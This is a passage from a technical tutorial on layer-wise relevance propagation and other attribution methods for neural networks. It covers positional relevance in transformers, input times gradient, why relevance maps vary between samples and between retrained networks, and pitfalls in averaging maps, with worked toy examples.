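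CP-LRP is a reasonable default for estimating the effect of removing single words from a short text. AttnLRP is more suitable for explaining why the model attended to certain tokens, since CP-LRP assigns no relevance to the queries and keys. You et al. tested only BERT and the small classifiers without softmax, so neither recommendation is certain to hold for current large language models. You et al. suggest that treating a whole attention block as one unit could reduce both errors, but they leave the rule for future work.

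### Relevance that belongs to position

Attention alone ignores token order, so transformers use positional encodings. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Others, including the LLaMA language models, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers assign relevance to the tokens but not to these encodings.

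When positional encodings are added at the input, leaving out their relevance breaks conservation. Suppose one element of a token's vector is 3, the position adds 1, and the sum has a relevance of 4. LRP-0 assigns 3 to the token and 1 to the position, so a map that shows only the token's share loses 1. Bakish and colleagues therefore treat each input as a pair of token and position. For rotary encodings, they take half the relevance of the rotated queries and half that of the rotated keys as the position's share, and collect it separately in each layer. A token's final score is the sum of its own relevance and that of its positions.

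They compared this method with AttnLRP by masking tokens or image patches in order of relevance. In LLaMA-2 7B, fine-tuned on IMDB, the new method reduced an error measure from AttnLRP's 7.63 to 6.52. In a smaller model, Tiny-LLaMA, the error fell from 8.07 to 4.92. The gain was proportionally smaller when LLaMA-3 8B predicted the next word without fine-tuning, from 41.7 to 40.5. For image classifiers, the new method was better at identifying the patches that mattered least to the prediction, but in half of the comparisons it was slightly worse at identifying those that mattered most.

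Maps of positional relevance alone often did about as well as AttnLRP, and for Tiny-LLaMA they had a lower error, 3.92. Position therefore seems to carry information that AttnLRP leaves out. But the final scores keep only positive contributions, so although the underlying rules conserve relevance, the map the user sees does not add up to the output and cannot show evidence against a class.

The correction also affects the choice between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Relevance can reach a rotation only through the queries and keys, and CP-LRP blocks that path by holding the attention weights fixed. Measuring the role of word order in a model such as LLaMA therefore requires sending relevance through the softmax, as AttnLRP does, despite the errors that You and colleagues found there.

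## Why relevance changes from one sample to the next

A pixel or time step can have high relevance in one sample and negative relevance in another, even though the network's weights are the same. Its value may differ between the samples, which changes its relevance even in a linear model. In a nonlinear network, relevance can also change when the value stays the same, because the slope of the output with respect to that input depends on the rest of the sample. For LRP-0 in a ReLU network, relevance is the input's value multiplied by this slope.

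### Relevance as input times gradient

The formula is the equivalence between LRP-0 and input × gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, derived it by following relevance through two layers. Take an input i, a hidden neuron j and an output neuron k. Under LRP-0, the part of k's relevance that reaches i through j is

(xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

If the ReLU neuron j is on, its activation aⱼ equals its weighted sum zⱼ, so the two cancel. The starting relevance Rₖ is the output score zₖ, so these cancel as well, which leaves xᵢ · wᵢⱼwⱼₖ. If j is off, aⱼ is zero and nothing passes through it. Adding up all the hidden neurons gives

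Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σ wᵢⱼwⱼₖ, summed over the neurons j that are on

This sum is the derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ. In a deeper network the same terms cancel at every layer, and the sum covers all paths from the input to the output that run only through active neurons:

Rᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

In the example network, x₁ has a path of weight 2 through h₁ and a path of weight −1 through h₂. At (3, 2), these weights add up to its slope of 1.

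Sixt and colleagues write the gradient as a product of the weight matrices and a mask for each layer. The masks record the activation pattern, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. The weight matrices are the same for all samples, so the gradient depends on the sample only through the masks. Samples with the same activation pattern have the same gradient, and among them the network behaves like a linear model.

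The formula holds under these conditions:

- Every layer uses LRP-0, or LRP-ε with an ε too small to affect the result.
- The denominators include the biases, and each bias keeps its share of the relevance.
- The backward pass starts from the target's own score, before any softmax or sigmoid.
- Max-pooling layers pass all relevance to the largest value.
- The network never multiplies neuron outputs together, as LSTM gates and attention do.
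- Each neuron's ratio of output to weighted sum equals the slope of its activation function.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that LRP-ε equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of each neuron's output to its summed input replaces its slope. For a ReLU neuron, the ratio and the slope are both 1 or both 0. For tanh they differ. At a sum of 2, the slope is 0.07 but the ratio is 0.48, the average slope between 0 and 2. The difference is much larger for a sigmoid near zero, because its output at zero is 0.5. At a sum of 0.01, its slope is 0.25 but its ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that in networks with sigmoid or softplus neurons, LRP-ε gave no meaningful maps of handwritten digits and concentrated relevance on a few pixels. They suspect that these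 large ratios are the cause.

Shrikumar and colleagues require the activation functions to be piecewise linear, but this condition is slightly too broad. A ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but when its input sum is 12, its slope is 0 and its ratio of output to input is 0.5.

### What can differ between two samples

The table applies LRP-0 to five samples of the example network. Three of them have the same output.

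| Sample | Output | Neurons on | Gradient | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 5 | h₁ and h₂ | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| (4, 2.5) | 6.5 | h₁ and h₂ | (1, 1) | 4 | 2.5 |
| (6, 4) | 10 | h₁ and h₂ | (1, 1) | 6 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 5 | h₁ | (2, −1) | 6 | −1 |
| (1, 3) | 5 | h₂ | (−1, 2) | −1 | 6 |

#### The value of the input

Between the samples (3, 2) and (4, 2.5), the gradient stays at (1, 1) and relevance changes only because the inputs do. The network's output depends on x₁ in the same way in both samples, as a linear model's output does in all samples.

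#### The activation pattern

At (3, 1), x₁ has the same value as at (3, 2) but twice the relevance, because the lower value of x₂ has switched h₂ off. At (3, 2), a small increase in x₁ lowers h₂ by the same amount and raises h₁ by twice as much. At (3, 1), h₂ is already zero and cannot fall, so x₁ acts only through h₁, which supports the output. The relevance of x₂ also changes sign, because its positive path ran through h₂. The two maps differ because the network responds differently to changes in the input at these two points.

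At (1, 3), h₂ is on and h₁ is off, and x₁ counts against the output. The maps of these samples differ because each describes the linear model that applies to its sample, so the difference does not by itself mean that the method is unstable.

In a transformer, the slopes also change because the network computes its attention weights from the input instead of storing them. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes these weights as contextual parameters for this reason. A transformer that forecasts a time series can therefore use different dependencies between the variables at different times, even if no neuron switches on or off.

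#### The score being explained

Doubling both values in the sample (3, 2) gives (6, 4). The output and all relevance also double, so x₁ keeps its 60% share. For the same reason, a brighter image or louder recording has more relevance everywhere in a network without biases.

Maps can also differ because they explain different classes, which is harder to spot. For class B, whose score is h₁ − h₂, the map at (3, 2) is (9, −6). At (3, 1), h₂ is zero, so classes A and B have the same score and the same map, (6, −1). Suppose a user explains the true class of each sample, and (3, 2) belongs to class B and (3, 1) to class A. The relevance of x₁ then falls from 9 to 6, but it would rise from 3 to 6 if the user explained class A both times. Comparing maps for different classes therefore cannot show how the network's use of an input changed between samples.

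#### The position of the feature

In images and time series, the same feature can appear in different places. Suppose h₁ slides along a series as a convolutional filter, computing ReLU(2a − b) for each pair of neighbouring values a and b, and the network sums the results. The table shows a short event at two positions.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
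| Relevance | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted series | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 7 in both cases, and the network responds to the event in the same way, but the relevance of time step 3 falls from 6 to 1. To compare samples time step by time step, a user first has to align them, for example at the start of a word or the peak of a heartbeat.

### What an inactive neuron hides

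Part of the change between (3, 2) and (3, 1) occurs because LRP-0 sends no relevance through neurons that are off. But as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, a ReLU neuron that doesn't fire can still carry information. At (3, 1), x₁ helps keep h₂ off. If x₁ were zero, h₂ would be 2.

The table compares the LRP-0 messages to x₁ with the amount by which the output falls when x₁ is set to zero.

| Sample | Measure | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Total |
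|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | LRP-0 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| (3, 2) | Setting x₁ to zero | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | LRP-0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (3, 1) | Setting x₁ to zero | 5 | −2 | 3 |

By both measures, x₁ supports the output more strongly at (3, 1). Under LRP-0, the whole change comes from losing the opposition through h₂, which goes from −3 to 0. Under the other measure, this opposition only weakens from −3 to −2.

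Ancona and colleagues relate LRP-0 relevance to the effect of setting an input to zero. Setting an input to zero changes the output by the input's value times its average gradient between zero and that value. LRP-0 uses only the gradient at the input's actual value. As x₁ rises from 0 to 3 with x₂ fixed at 1, the gradient is −1 at first, then 1 and finally 2, so LRP-0 multiplies 3 by 2.

### Rules that depend on more than the pattern

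Under LRP-0, each neuron's shares also depend on the activations, but this dependence cancels between layers and does not affect the final map. Under other rules, it does not cancel. The table shows two samples with the same x₁ and activation pattern. As in the earlier comparison of rules, the output layer uses LRP-0 and the first layer uses the rule named.

| Rule in the first layer | Map for (3, 2) | Map for (3, 2.5) |
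|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (3, 2) | (3, 2.5) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (4.2, 0.8) | (3.56, 1.94) |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | (4, 1) | (3.5, 2) |

With LRP-0, the relevance of x₁ stays at 3 because neither its value nor its slope has changed. With LRP-γ, it falls because the higher value of x₂ lowers h₁ from 4 to 3.5, which leaves less relevance to divide. The share that x₁ receives rises from 12/10 to 12/9.5, but not enough to offset the drop in h₁. With α = 1 and β = 0, x₁ receives all the relevance of h₁, so its relevance falls with h₁.

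In deep Taylor decomposition, an input's relevance equals its value times a factor that is assumed to be roughly constant. Samek and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that a single input has little effect on the large sums used to compute the factor. Their argument covers a change in one input of a wide layer, but two different photographs differ in nearly every activation, so their factors can differ considerably too. A user of LRP-γ or LRP-αβ therefore can't conclude that a neuron switched on or off just because its relevance changed.

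### Jumps where a neuron switches

Relevance maps can differ between samples even when the network's behaviour barely changes. At (2, 1.01), h₁ is 2.99 and h₂ is 0.02, so the output is 3.01. At (2, 0.99), h₁ is 3.01 and h₂ is 0, so the output is again 3.01. But the LRP-0 map changes from (2, 1.01) to (4, −0.99). The relevance of x₁ doubles and that of x₂ changes sign, although x₂ has moved by only 0.02 and h₂ supplied less than 1% of the output before it switched off.

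Although h₂ is barely active at (2, 1.01), LRP-0 sends messages of −2 and 2.02 from it, and both disappear when it switches off. In general, when a neuron switches on or off, each input's relevance jumps by that input's contribution to the neuron times the slope from the neuron to the output. Without a bias, the contributions add up to zero at the boundary, so the jumps cancel in the total and a conservation check doesn't detect them.

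A bias can also make relevance change abruptly when the input changes only slightly. A neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0.01 at x = 10.01, and LRP-0 assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias. Just below x = 10, it assigns zero to both. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* calls this a thresholding artifact of input × gradient.

Montavon and colleagues require a good explanation to be continuous, meaning that nearly equal inputs with nearly equal predictions should have nearly equal maps. They measure violations by the largest ratio of the change in the map to the distance between two inputs. Between (2, 1.01) and (2, 0.99), the absolute changes in relevance add up to 4 over a distance of 0.02, a ratio of 200. Moving the samples ten times closer to the boundary raises the ratio to 2,000, and it grows without limit as they move closer still.

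#### What stabilised rules do

The other rules nearly remove the jump:

| Method | Map for (2, 1.01) | Map for (2, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 1.01) | (4, −0.99) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (2.96, −0.72) | (3.00, −0.74) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (3.40, −0.39) | (3.44, −0.43) |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | (2.99, 0.02) | (3.01, 0) |
| Input × average gradient over noisy copies | (2.93, 0.07) | (3.07, −0.07) |

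The three LRP variants that avoid the jump do so by shrinking the messages from barely active neurons, so the messages from h₂ fade out as it switches off. LRP-ε avoids the jump only if ε is not too small. With ε = 0.001, the relevance of x₁ still jumps from 2.09 to 4.00.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* claims that LRP avoids discontinuities because it does not rely on gradients. This is a fair description of rules such as LRP-γ, but it is wrong for LRP-0 in a ReLU network, which is equivalent to a gradient-based calculation. An example from Montavon and colleagues supports the narrower claim. Along the line x₁ = x₂, the scores from sensitivity analysis and a simple Taylor decomposition jumped, while those from LRP based on deep Taylor decomposition changed smoothly.

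Each rule in the table gives the two samples similar maps, but the maps differ from rule to rule. LRP-ε and LRP-γ give x₂ negative relevance, while the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives it almost none. A smooth map is therefore not necessarily correct. Smoothing also shrinks differences that reflect a real change in slope. Between (3, 2) and (3, 1), the relevance of x₁ doubles from 3 to 6 under LRP-0, but rises only from 4.2 to 5.45 under LRP-γ.

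#### What averaging over noise does

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the sample, each with random noise added, without changing the propagation rule. The last row of the table uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and multiplies the average gradient by the original input. The neuron h₂ is on in 54% of the noisy copies of (2, 1.01) and in 46% of those of (2, 0.99), so the average gradients are similar. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves more generally that, with enough noisy copies, small changes in the input produce only small changes in the SmoothGrad map.

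The amount of noise sets the size of the neighbourhood that the map describes. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that SmoothGrad finds the linear model that best matches the network's gradients around the sample, and that its result approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks. With a standard deviation of 0.001, h₂ would almost never switch in the example and the jump would come back. The smoothed map also no longer adds up exactly to the output. Its total here is 3.00 instead of 3.01, and the gap can be larger in other cases.

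Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero does not help in the example network. It averages the gradient over scaled-down copies of the sample, and because the network has no biases, scaling a sample down never switches a neuron on or off. It does help for ReLU(x − 10). At x = 10.01, most of the scaled-down copies lie below the threshold, where the gradient is zero, so x gets a relevance of 0.01, which matches the output.

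Noisy copies of a sample also help in judging differences between real samples. If a pixel's relevance varies widely between the copies while the output barely changes, a difference of similar size between two real samples is weak evidence that the network treats them differently.

### How explanations should vary: the Lorenz-63 study

It is usually impossible to say how much a map should vary, because nobody knows the correct explanation for each sample. The Lorenz-63 system is an exception, since its equations are known:

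dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − βz

In this system, the influence of one variable on another depends on the state. In the second equation, the slope of dy/dt with respect to z is −x, so a rise in z lowers dy/dt when x is positive and raises it when x is negative. An explanation that gave z the same role in every state would be wrong.

Higgs and colleagues used the standard parameters σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. Their network has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU neurons and forecasts the state 0.25 time units ahead. They trained it on part of a simulated trajectory of 2,000 time units, and its forecasts accounted for 99.99% of the variance in the test data. They then took states from a new trajectory and explained the forecast of each of the three variables separately.

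#### References from the equations

The equations determine how a small change in the current state alters the state 0.25 time units later. For each state, these effects form a 3 × 3 matrix of slopes, which is used as the gradient but is calculated without the network. Higgs and colleagues used this matrix to build a reference for each family of methods. For sensitivity, the reference is the slopes themselves. For LRP and input × gradient, it is the slopes multiplied by the current state. The slopes averaged along a path from a baseline are the reference for integrated gradients and for Shapley values, which average an input's effect over combinations of the other inputs.

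They tested three versions of LRP. The first used LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 in every layer. The other two did the same except in the penultimate layer, where one used LRP-γ and the other used LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0.

#### How LRP varied over the states

The maps from LRP-ε resembled those from input × gradient, as expected from the equivalence. They gave x and y little relevance near the crossing between the lobes, where x and y are so small that multiplying them by their gradients gives a small result, even though the gradients are steep. The relevance of z was highest near the top of the lobes, where z is furthest from zero.

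The choice of rule changed this pattern. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 in just one layer moved relevance towards the lower parts of the lobes, where z is below 20. LRP-γ had a similar effect, mainly for y and z. When the sign of a predicted quantity matters, Higgs and colleagues advise against rules that discard opposing evidence, because weather and climate often result from a balance of opposing effects.

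Over 500 states, each family of methods agreed best with its own reference. Excluding the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, the sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for the other question. Agreement in sign was less informative, at 0.90 to 1.00 for matching references and 0.65 to 0.76 for the others. In this system, the equations therefore also produce most of the variation in the LRP-ε and LRP-γ maps, so that variation was correct.

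#### Where the explanations depart from the physics

The agreement varied from state to state. At each state, Higgs and colleagues compared the direction of the attribution matrix with that of its reference, and measured how unequally the system stretches small disturbances in different directions. The stretching is most unequal at the crossing, where some disturbances grow quickly. For six of the seven methods, all but LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, the error of the explanation fell as the stretching became more unequal, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80.

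Forecast errors showed the opposite trend, rising slightly with the inequality (rank correlation 0.23). The explanations were thus least realistic inside the stable lobes, where the network forecasts best. Higgs and colleagues' explanation is that errors grow slowly in the lobes, so a network can forecast well there even if its slopes are wrong. At the crossing, wrong slopes would quickly lead to bad forecasts, so training has to get them right.

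This pattern may be partly due to the measure. Slopes are larger at the crossing, so an error of a given size in the network's slopes changes the direction of the matrix less there than in the lobes. Even so, a map from the lobes can correctly describe the network's calculation when the network's slopes are wrong.

Higgs and colleagues also conclude that a map that changes quickly may be realistic, because a small change in the input can have a large effect in a system with tipping points. Robustness tests penalise a method if a small change in the input changes the map. The jump between (2, 1.01) and (2, 0.99) differs because the output did not react. Before treating a sudden change in a map as an error, a user should check whether the prediction, or its response to further changes, has also shifted.

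### The same sample in a retrained network

The variation so far occurs within one trained network. Retraining the network on the same data also changes the relevance, because the starting weights, the order of the training samples and the neurons that dropout temporarily switches off are all random.

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training sample. The example network gives 6 for (3, 3), with the map (3, 3). A network that computes ReLU(2x₁) gives the same output for every such sample, but its map for (3, 3) is (6, 0). Each map is correct for its own network. The data do not determine which input a network should use, and comparing the two networks' accuracy on such samples would not reveal the difference.

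Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied this systematically in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that perform about equally well on the same task. The researchers used three tabular and two image datasets. For each setting they trained 100 networks, varying either one of the starting weights, the data order and dropout, or all three. In each group of networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

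Apicella and colleagues used LRP and three other attribution methods, and compared maps only when two networks predicted the same class for the same sample. They measured how much the most relevant inputs, such as the top 10%, overlapped between the two maps. For the top 10%, two random rankings would overlap by 10% on average. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than other sources of chance did, while on images the effects of these sources differed less. Even when networks had similar accuracy and made the same prediction, their most relevant inputs could differ. Apicella and colleagues caution that a low overlap does not prove that the networks compute their answers by different mechanisms.

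Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, give more direct evidence about LRP. They fine-tuned 200 copies of a pretrained language model per task, changing only the random seed, and selected copies whose accuracy did not differ significantly. They explained the predictions of these copies on texts that all of them labelled the same way. To measure stability, they correlated each copy's map with the average map of the others, then averaged the correlations.

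How closely the maps agreed depended on the task. In one task, every sentence had ten words, and the two classes differed only in whether the sentence contained "John" or "James". The maps of 100 copies of the model agreed almost perfectly and highlighted the name. In another version, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" identified the second class. All copies still had to learn the same distinction, but stability for that class fell to around 0.7. LRP can give relevance only to words that are in the text, and the evidence for this class is a missing word.

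The score of 0.7 compares with about 0 for random maps. Some of this agreement may reflect shared positional patterns instead of evidence for the class, because the words with the highest average relevance were mostly at the start and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

Loncour and colleagues found a similar difference with real texts. Maps were more stable for classifying scientific abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics than for separating news reports from opinion articles. They attribute this to the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary, although the texts also differed in length and language. All copies started from the same pretrained weights, with only the final classification layer initialized randomly, so networks trained entirely from scratch could differ more.

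Stable maps across training runs do not always mean that a method is good. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), a review, describes an experiment by Eitel and Ritter, who trained the same network ten times and compared four attribution methods. The average maps differed significantly between runs for every method, but LRP and guided backpropagation were the most consistent. The review concludes that this protocol cannot assess a method's robustness. If the ten networks have learned different things, their maps should differ. A method can also appear consistent because it ignores much of the network. Sixt and colleagues found that the maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, depend little on the later layers.

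Explaining why a deployed network made a particular prediction requires only that network, but a claim about the data, such as which brain regions indicate a disease, requires maps from several networks trained with different random seeds. The user can compute each network's maps for the same samples, then compare how much a sample's map varies between networks with how much maps vary between samples in one network. If the two are similar, a difference between two patients' maps may be no larger than the difference that another random seed would have produced for a single patient.

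## Averaging relevance over many samples

To make a claim about a network as a whole, users most often average the maps of many samples. With N samples, the mean relevance of input i is

R̄ᵢ = (1/N) · Σₙ Rᵢ(xₙ)

where Rᵢ(xₙ) is its relevance in sample n. Before calculating this mean, the user has to decide whether to keep the signs, whether to rescale each map, which classes to combine and whether to include wrong predictions. Depending on these decisions, the same set of maps can produce different rankings of the inputs.

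### Signed or absolute values

In the linear model f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃, the relevance of an input is its weight times its value, so its mean signed relevance is its weight times its mean value. Standardised inputs have a mean of zero, so each input's mean signed relevance is also zero, whatever its weight, because positive relevance in some samples cancels negative relevance in others.

Taking the absolute value of each relevance before averaging stops positive and negative values from cancelling. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, their mean absolute value is 0.80, so the mean absolute relevance of xᵢ is 0.80 · |wᵢ|.

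Another way is to keep the signs but average the relevance only over samples of one class, for example those with a positive output. In these samples x₁ tends to be positive and x₃ tends to be negative, and both contribute positively on average. For independent normal inputs, each input's mean relevance is then proportional to its squared weight.

| Average | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, all samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
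| Absolute, all samples | 2.39 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Signed, samples with positive output | 1.92 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

The absolute average makes x₁ three times as important as x₃, and the average over one class makes it nine times as important. Neither average shows that raising x₃ lowers the output, because the sign of a relevance value depends on the signs of both the weight and the input. The user can find the direction by plotting the relevance of x₃ against the value of x₃, which gives a line with a slope of −1.

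The average absolute relevance is proportional to the weights only if all inputs have the same distribution. Suppose one input records a rare event that occurs in 1% of samples. After standardisation, its mean absolute value is 0.20, compared with 0.80 for a normally distributed input, so its average absolute relevance is a quarter as large for the same weight. Yet in the samples where the event occurs, its relevance is about ten times its weight.

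Averaging absolute values can also make noise look important. If a pixel's relevance fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 1, its signed mean approaches zero as the number of samples grows, but its mean absolute relevance stays near 0.8. Both averages are therefore worth calculating. If an input has a high absolute mean but a signed mean near zero, its relevance is positive in some samples and negative in others, and the user has to look at individual maps to find out whether this reflects evidence or noise.

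The result also depends on whether relevances are added before or after taking absolute values. If a sensor has relevances of 4 and −3 at two time steps, adding first gives 1, and taking absolute values first gives 7. With the rule α = 1, β = 0 and a positive starting relevance, the signed and absolute averages are the same, but only because the rule has already discarded the opposing evidence.

### Which samples count, and for how much

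Samples with high outputs dominate an average of raw relevance. In the example network, the sample (30, 20) has an output of 50 and the relevance map (30, 20), and the sample (1, 3) has an output of 5 and the map (−1, 6). The average of the two maps is (14.5, 13), which gives x₁ slightly more relevance than x₂. Dividing each map by its output first gives (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.2, 1.2), which average to (0.2, 0.8), so x₂ now has much more relevance than x₁. The raw average shows which inputs contributed most to the total output across the dataset, while the rescaled average weights every prediction equally, including those with low outputs.

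Dividing by the output fails when the output is close to zero. At (3, 2.9), the score of class B is 0.3 and its map is (9, −8.7). Division turns this into (30, −29), which could outweigh dozens of ordinary maps. Dividing by the sum of the absolute relevances is safer and gives (0.51, −0.49).

An average of relevance over several classes mostly reflects the largest one. In *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers*, Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2023) trained a network to assign 30-second stretches of sleep recordings to five stages. One stage made up 46.8% of the samples, so they averaged relevance separately for each combination of true and predicted stage.

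Relevance can also be averaged separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Averaging only the correct ones shows what the network relies on when it succeeds, but it can leave out much of the data and hide the causes of errors. The sleep network recognised only 46% of the samples from NREM1, the lightest stage of sleep, so an average over its correct predictions for this stage excludes more than half of the samples. In one person's recording, a burst of muscle activity raised the relevance of the muscle signal and led to a misclassification. A separate average of the incorrect predictions can show whether such a signal often accompanies errors.

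### Averages that match no sample

In the example network, the sample (3, 1) has the map (6, −1) and the sample (1, 3) has the map (−1, 6). The average of the two maps, (2.5, 2.5), fits neither sample, because in both samples one input contributes more than the whole output and the other contributes negatively. The average makes it look as if the network adds two equally important inputs. The sample (2.5, 2.5), for which both hidden neurons are on, has exactly this LRP-0 map. Averaging absolute values doesn't solve the problem, because the result, (3.5, 3.5), still makes the inputs look equally important.

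The average relevance also depends on the mix of samples. If 80% of a dataset resembles (3, 1) and 20% resembles (1, 3), the average becomes (4.6, 0.4). Two hospitals could therefore run the same network on different groups of patients and report different features as important, even though the network processes data from each type of patient the same way at both hospitals.

Like class prototypes, averaged LRP maps don't show how individual samples differ. *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2019) recommends LRP as a complement to prototypes because it explains one sample at a time, but averaging the maps loses this advantage.

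A map of standard deviations can show where the average relevance is not typical of individual samples. For the two samples above, the standard deviation of each input's relevance is 3.5, which is larger than the mean of 2.5. A large standard deviation can have many causes, including ordinary differences in the inputs. Clustering the samples' relevance maps can then show whether they fall into separate groups.

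### Features that move

Averaging relevance works only if the same pixel or time step means the same thing in every sample. The short event from the earlier time-series example, with values 3 and 1 in a series of zeros, has relevances of 6 and 1 wherever it occurs. Suppose it starts at a random point in each series of 100 steps. Each map shows the event clearly, as two values above zero and 98 zeros, but the average approaches 0.07 (the output of 7 divided by 100) at every step except near the ends. A network that relied slightly on every time step in every sample could produce the same flat line, and more samples only make the line flatter.

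Smaller shifts also distort the average. If the start of the event varies over only five steps, the highest average relevance falls from 6 to 1.4. Where relevance alternates between positive and negative, as it can along a wave, a shift of one step may cancel most of it in the average. As a rule of thumb, the position of a feature should vary by less than its width.

#### How to align samples

Some data need no alignment. On a climate map with a fixed grid, each point is the same place on Earth in every sample. In many brain experiments, the recording starts when a picture appears, so each time step comes at the same delay after the picture. Other data must be aligned to a landmark, such as the peak of a heartbeat, and the user shifts each relevance map by the same amount as its sample.

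When relevance maps are aligned to a landmark before averaging, the landmark should come from the input or a separate record of events, not from the maps themselves. Shifting each map so that its highest value falls at the same step produces a peak in the average even if the maps are pure noise. If each map has 100 independent, normally distributed values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its highest value is about 2.5 on average, so the average of the aligned maps has a peak of about 2.5 and is close to 0 elsewhere.

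#### When there is nothing to align

Some recordings have no suitable landmark. *Novel Approach Explains Spatio-Spectral Interactions in Raw Electroencephalogram Deep Learning Classifiers* (Ellis, Sattiraju and colleagues, 2023) used electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The 58 participants, 30 of whom had major depression, rested with their eyes closed, so no event marked a common starting point. The dataset had 5,892 segments of 25 seconds, each with 5,000 time steps from 19 electrodes.

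The researchers rescaled the absolute relevance in each map to add up to 1, then added up each electrode's share over time. Fp1 and Fp2, at the front of the head, had more relevance for people with depression, while P4 and T6, further back on the right, had more for people without it. Because this procedure doesn't compare time steps, it avoids the alignment problem, but it also discards all information about time. The finding is also based on limited data, because the researchers explained only the test samples of their best network, about a tenth of all samples. That network classified all of its test samples correctly, but the average balanced accuracy across the ten training runs was 76%.

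Adding up relevance by frequency, with the virtual inspection layer described earlier, is another option when the network responds to a repeated pattern.

### How many samples are enough

Even when averaging makes sense, the average of a limited number of maps differs by chance from the average that unlimited data would give. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) derive bounds on this error in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. They study averages over altered copies of one image, such as copies with different colours or added noise. The mathematics also applies to different images drawn independently from the same source.

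The derivation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which concerns averages of independent values that stay within a fixed range. Solved for the number of samples m, it is

m = W² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

where W is the width of the range, t is the largest acceptable error and δ is the permitted probability of a larger one. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

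This rate is the same for gradients and LRP, but W depends on the method. The table shows the limits that Binder and colleagues derive for a network with n layers. The LRP rows assume a starting relevance of 1, and the last column gives the number of samples needed for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence.

| Method | W for n layers | W for 3 layers | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 1 | 738 |
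| LRP-γ, γ = 100 | 1.22 · 2.22ⁿ⁻¹ | 6.0 | about 26,700 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 3 · 4ⁿ⁻¹ | 48 | about 1.7 million |
| Gradient | Depends on the size of the weights | – | – |

These are worst cases, so real maps may need far fewer samples. The result for LRP-γ also assumes that in every neuron with some positive contributions, the negative contributions add up to less than √γ times the positive ones (ten times for γ = 100). Binder and colleagues did not check this assumption in their experiments.

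#### A worked calculation

With α = 1 and β = 0, no relevance is negative and the total stays at 1, so the relevance of a single pixel lies between 0 and 1 and W is 1. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, the formula gives

m = ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 738

This applies to one pixel chosen in advance. For the guarantee to cover all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image at once, the user can divide the 5% risk equally among them, which gives δ = 0.05/784 and

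m = ln(2 · 784/0.05) / 0.005 = 10.353 / 0.005 ≈ 2,071

Covering 784 pixels instead of one takes less than three times as many samples because m depends only on the logarithm of δ.

But an error of 0.05 is too large to locate features. A total relevance of 1 spread over 784 pixels averages about 0.0013 per pixel, so the permitted error is 39 times the average relevance. Reducing the error to 0.0013 for all pixels would take about 3.2 million samples. The bound is loose because it allows for a pixel receiving all the relevance in some samples and none in others, which rarely happens in practice.

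#### What the convergence experiments show

Binder and colleagues also measured convergence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they made two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies, averaged the maps in each set and measured the distance between the two averages. They compared LRP with the squared gradient and with input × gradient in three networks.

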